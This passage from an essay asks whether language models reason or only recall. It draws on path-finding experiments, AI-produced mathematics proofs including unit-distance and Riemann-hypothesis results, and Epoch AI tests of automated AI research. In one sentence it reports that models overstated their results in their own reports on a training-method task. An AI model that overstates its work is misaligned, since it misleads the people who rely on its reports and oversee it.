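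The trained embedding of each subject combined the answers to all of its relations, and the rest of the network picked out the one needed for the question. To check this, Ravfogel and colleagues invented new facts, calculated embeddings that should encode them, and put these into the model without changing the rest of the network. Without further training, the model correctly answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts. The path-star study lacks this kind of direct intervention, although Ravfogel and colleagues tested recall of single facts rather than chains.

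Storing facts this way has a drawback. When the embeddings were too small, 78–84% of the model's errors were true facts about the right subject but the wrong relation, as if it had named a person's birthplace when asked for their employer.

Chains of different relations are also much harder to store than the arms of a path-star graph. With 10 relations, there are 10³ = 1,000 possible three-step questions about one person, such as who employs the spouse of their doctor. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that for a model to answer such questions without written steps, either its embeddings must grow roughly in line with the number of possible chains, or the rest of the network must grow with the number of facts. A model that writes out its steps avoids this problem because it needs only one fact at a time. In the path-star task, by contrast, each leaf has a single useful property, the arm it belongs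 to. A model could therefore do well on ten-hop paths and still fail on two-hop questions about people, as several of the models that learned invented facts did.

For symbolic tasks, the path-star experiment gives the foundation account some of its strongest support. After memorising only edges and practising on other paths, the model can correctly answer questions about paths it has never seen. With frozen embeddings, it fails. The experiment also changes what the account means, because part of the inference seems to take place during memorisation, leaving the model little searching to do when it receives a question.

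There is much less evidence from ordinary language. The path-star models were small or medium-sized, and they learned arbitrary symbols rather than text. Ravfogel and colleagues also examined pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. On facts from Wikipedia that the models already knew, a probe of a model's internal activity for the subject identified the answer 53–55% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 14–18% of the time. The models evidently store many facts in a form that a simple calculation can read, but the probes covered only single facts and could not show whether the models use that form to answer. A corresponding test for language would teach a pretrained model many separate facts from text, then check whether it can connect distant ones without writing out the steps.

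## Mathematics problems with no published solution

The path-star models found paths that were not in their training data, but the researchers who built the graphs already knew every answer. In 2026, language models solved mathematics problems that had no published solution, so they cannot have recalled one from training.

Open problems are a harder test of the substitution account than altered questions, which a model may still solve with a memorised template. An open problem has no established method, and a model is very unlikely to guess a long proof in which one wrong step can ruin the result. Solving an open problem is therefore evidence that the model did not recall the answer, though it may have memorised the techniques, definitions and earlier theorems that the proof uses.

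Someone also has to check that the problem was open. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that a model had solved ten open problems from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list, pointed out within days that the model had only found solutions already in print, as Mentat's *The redemption proof* (2026) recounts.

### A problem about distances

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a problem that Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs of points can be exactly 1 apart if you place n points in a plane. Points in a row, spaced 1 apart, give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours and each pair involves two points.

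Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. If adjacent points are 1/5 apart, five steps make a distance of 1. A point three steps across and four steps up is also 1 away, because 3² + 4² = 5². Counting every direction, each point has 12 partners instead of four, except near the edges, so there are about 6n pairs. With a spacing of 1/65, each has 36 partners. But a finer grid needs more points before most of them are far enough from the edges. The best spacing for each n gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Because C/log log n shrinks towards 0 as n increases, the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better.

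The grid works because of the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. Each is a point on the grid. In this system 5 is not prime, because it equals (2 + i)(2 − i). Squaring 2 + i gives 3 + 4i, the point three steps across and four up. Numbers with more factors of this kind give more points at the same distance from the origin.

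The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems, whose richer symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. According to OpenAI (2026), it used infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory, two established parts of algebraic number theory, to show that suitable systems exist. For infinitely many values of n, its arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed number above 0. This disproves the conjecture, which requires the extra term in the exponent to shrink towards 0 as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

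Number theorists already knew these tools, but the link to distances in the plane surprised them. In the announcement, Noga Alon, a specialist in the field, called the answer surprising and the use of number theory "elegant and clever". Bloom gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem. He thought it showed that constructions from number theory could contribute much more to such questions than mathematicians had suspected. Another mathematician, Arul Shankar, credited current models with "original ingenious ideas".

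OpenAI chose which remarks to include in its announcement, but *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) also gives a shorter and somewhat more general version of the proof, which any specialist can check. Daniel Litt, a co-author, wrote that the disproof was the first autonomous AI result that he found exciting in itself (Ars Technica, *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans*, 2026).

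The model also reached a conclusion that most experts had thought false. Most text written about the problem before 2026 would have suggested that the conjecture was true, so a model that repeated the prevailing opinion would have tried to prove it. OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search through proof strategies. The result therefore fits poorly with the strict substitution account, though the training data very probably included the number theory used in the proof.

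### Results on hundreds of problems

More successes followed, so the first is less likely to have been an accident of which problem someone tried. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes results from August 2026 on long-standing problems in areas from coding theory to group theory. The tokens used to find all ten solutions cost about $2,000 at the prices of the company's Sol model.

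On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The company also released many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

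A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

The training data is unlikely to have contained unnoticed solutions to hundreds of open problems. However, the release shows where the model succeeded, not how often it would succeed on a typical problem. OpenAI had given it about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made reportable progress on about 9%. The solved problems may be those that only required combining existing techniques in a way nobody had yet found. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the problems also differ greatly in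 importance, although the unit distance result shows that AI can make highly significant contributions.

The origin of a proof can also be disputed. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origin had already spread among mathematicians, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. The unit distance proof is better evidence on memorisation because its ingredients and history are clearer.

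### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how closely the number of primes follows a simple estimate. If each whole number x above 1 had a 1/ln x chance of being prime, we would expect about 78,627 primes up to a million. There are actually 78,498, a difference of 129. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the hypothesis as limiting this difference, for primes up to n, to roughly the square root of n, apart from slowly growing factors. For a million, the square root is 1,000. The "stochastic parrots" in his title is ironic.

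Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had developed with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs had checked the proof.

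*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes part of Alpöge's explanation. He describes the argument as a descendant of one by Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for function fields, number systems in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses multiplicity, the number of times a root is repeated, to limit how many points a set can contain. For example, a polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeats, so if it has a root repeated ten times at every point in a set, the set can contain at most ten points.

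Differentiating a polynomial reveals its repeated roots, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Work on a simplified problem led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of theta lifts instead. A theta lift is an established method for turning one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate multiplicity. Claude suggested that, for a weighted count of primes up to X, the chain should have length √X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million. Alpöge singles out this suggestion as one that would astonish other mathematicians.

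The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta Magazine* that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Some of the results it uses may be very recent. Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement of a result about a "Stepanov determinant" and ends with the proof on 16 November.

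An earlier attempt by Claude also built on decades of existing research. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related question. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement about the zeros of a certain function (the inputs at which it equals 0). Claude raised the proven minimum share of zeros that satisfy this statement from 41.6% to 67.2%.

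Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, calls the proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis amazing but doubts that it shows much general ability. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), he writes that the proof required extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician and that he had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it. He compares it to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess, which relied on brute force and carried over to little else.

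Marcus's point about guidance is well founded. Alpöge says that he chose the line of attack and found the right setting for it, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him near the end. The proof is therefore weaker evidence of what a model can do alone than the unit distance result is. Marcus's claim about new techniques is less well supported. He wrote two days after the release, and Alpöge describes one of the ideas in the toy problem as new. Few outsiders can judge whether the techniques are new, because Alpöge has not published a readable version of the proof. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that such a version would run to about 60,000 pages. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas.

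Marcus also stresses that Claude had help from Lean and its library, Mathlib, to which hundreds of people have contributed. A program that rejects invalid steps lets a model try many ideas and keep the ones that work, so a correct proof may owe something to trial and error. But Lean does not identify which valid steps lead towards the goal. Similarly, in the path-finding experiments, knowing the edges was not enough to choose a path. If every step of a 20-step proof offered ten valid options and only one sequence worked, there would be 10²⁰ sequences to try. The model therefore needs a way to select promising steps, whether by reasoning or by analogy with proofs it has memorised.

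### A training method the models had not seen

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested invention outside mathematics. It asked two models to devise an AI training method as good as a recent human-invented one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models also overstated their results in their reports.

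Two newer models with prior knowledge of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task. The improvement would fit the substitution account if prior knowledge caused it, but newer models are also generally more capable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of knowledge. Recalling the method was also not enough, because the models still had to turn it into a working procedure.

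The low scores are compatible with the successes in mathematics. Epoch AI chose one task in advance, whereas the October release reported only the successes from about 4,000 problems, leaving out roughly nine in ten of the problems. A model that can solve some open problems will still fail on most. A model can also check a step in a proof by logic, but it has to run an experiment to find out whether a training method works, and the experiment costs money and may give an unclear result.

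In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. Researchers constantly reuse ideas too, so this is not in itself a failure of reasoning. Relying on a first attempt is a clearer weakness, because it means the model did not look for a better idea when the familiar one was poor.

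### Whether recombining known techniques is reasoning

Both sides of this debate can accept that the models used memorised techniques. They disagree about whether reasoning consists of combining such techniques or requires something more.

John Pavlus's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes how unsettled the question is. Researchers at Apple called the models' reasoning an illusion after it collapsed on larger puzzles, but models later won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and solved the unit distance problem. Pavlus describes the basic procedure of reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from one another. A correct proof has that form even if its techniques are old. His title refers to the remaining doubt about whether the process that produced the steps also counts as reasoning.

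*The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) gives a mathematical account of how learned steps can produce new solutions. It treats a chain of thought as a path through a graph, where each node is a short stretch of recent text and each edge adds the next token. If the recent text contains everything needed to choose the next token, a model that has learned the edges can join them into paths that were not in its training data.

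They prove that a model needs to see only a few paths to encounter most of the edges. If E is the number of edges and training paths are drawn at random, the expected number of examples needed to cover all but a fraction ε of the paths is at most E/ε. A path counts as covered if each of its edges occurs in at least one example. Suppose a problem takes ten choices in a row, with five options each time, and any option can follow any other. There are 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) paths but only 9 × 25 = 225 edges between successive choices. To cover 95% of the paths, a model would need on average at most 225/0.05 = 4,500 examples, or about 0.05% of all paths.

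Small transformers behaved much as the theorem predicts. In some tests, models trained on as little as one path in 10¹¹ gave a reasonable probability to more than 95% of all paths. They also learned paths longer than any in their training data. When the researchers disguised the edges by relabelling tokens according to their position, the models needed many more examples, which showed that they had learned the particular steps they saw rather than the hidden pattern behind them.

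This is a precise version of the foundation account, in which stored steps make new solutions possible. It also resembles the finding that models learn procedures from their pretraining documents. But the theorem covers only paths whose every edge occurs in the training data. In the unit distance proof, the number theory and Erdős's use of Gaussian integers were familiar, but the connection between class field towers and distances in the plane was new. That connection can be counted either as a new path made up of known techniques or as a single new edge. The theorem doesn't settle which, because it is about tokens rather than mathematical ideas.

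On a stricter standard, a model reasons only if it produces a technique or concept that it did not learn. Marcus appeals to a similar idea when he complains that the Riemann proof introduced no new concepts, though he does not propose it as a definition. The standard has some merit, because a language model has read far more mathematics than any person and may find a connection between two fields by remembering both, where a human expert knows only one. Bloom expects AI to solve more problems by revealing unexpected connections and pushing existing methods to their limits.

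Most human mathematicians would fail that standard most of the time. Erdős's own 1946 construction applied the Gaussian integers, which mathematicians had studied for more than a century, to a new question. If a person had found the link to class field towers, colleagues would have admired the reasoning without asking for a new branch of number theory. A few people have invented concepts that changed mathematics, as Évariste Galois did when he used groups to study equations. A test that only such work can pass measures rare originality, and under it ordinary journal proofs would not count as reasoning either.

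The unit distance proof counts as reasoning in the sense used here, which requires steps that work on new problems but doesn't require the steps themselves to be new. A defender of the substitution account could reply that the model only recombined memorised patterns. But they would then be giving up the account's prediction that models do little better than guess on unfamiliar problems, and their position would differ from the foundation account mainly in how reasoning is defined.

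The published proofs do not show how much the models depended on what they had memorised. A direct test would be to train a comparable model on data without class field towers and give it the unit distance problem. If it failed where the original succeeded, the memorised theory was probably necessary. If it derived the missing theory itself, it would meet even the stricter standard.
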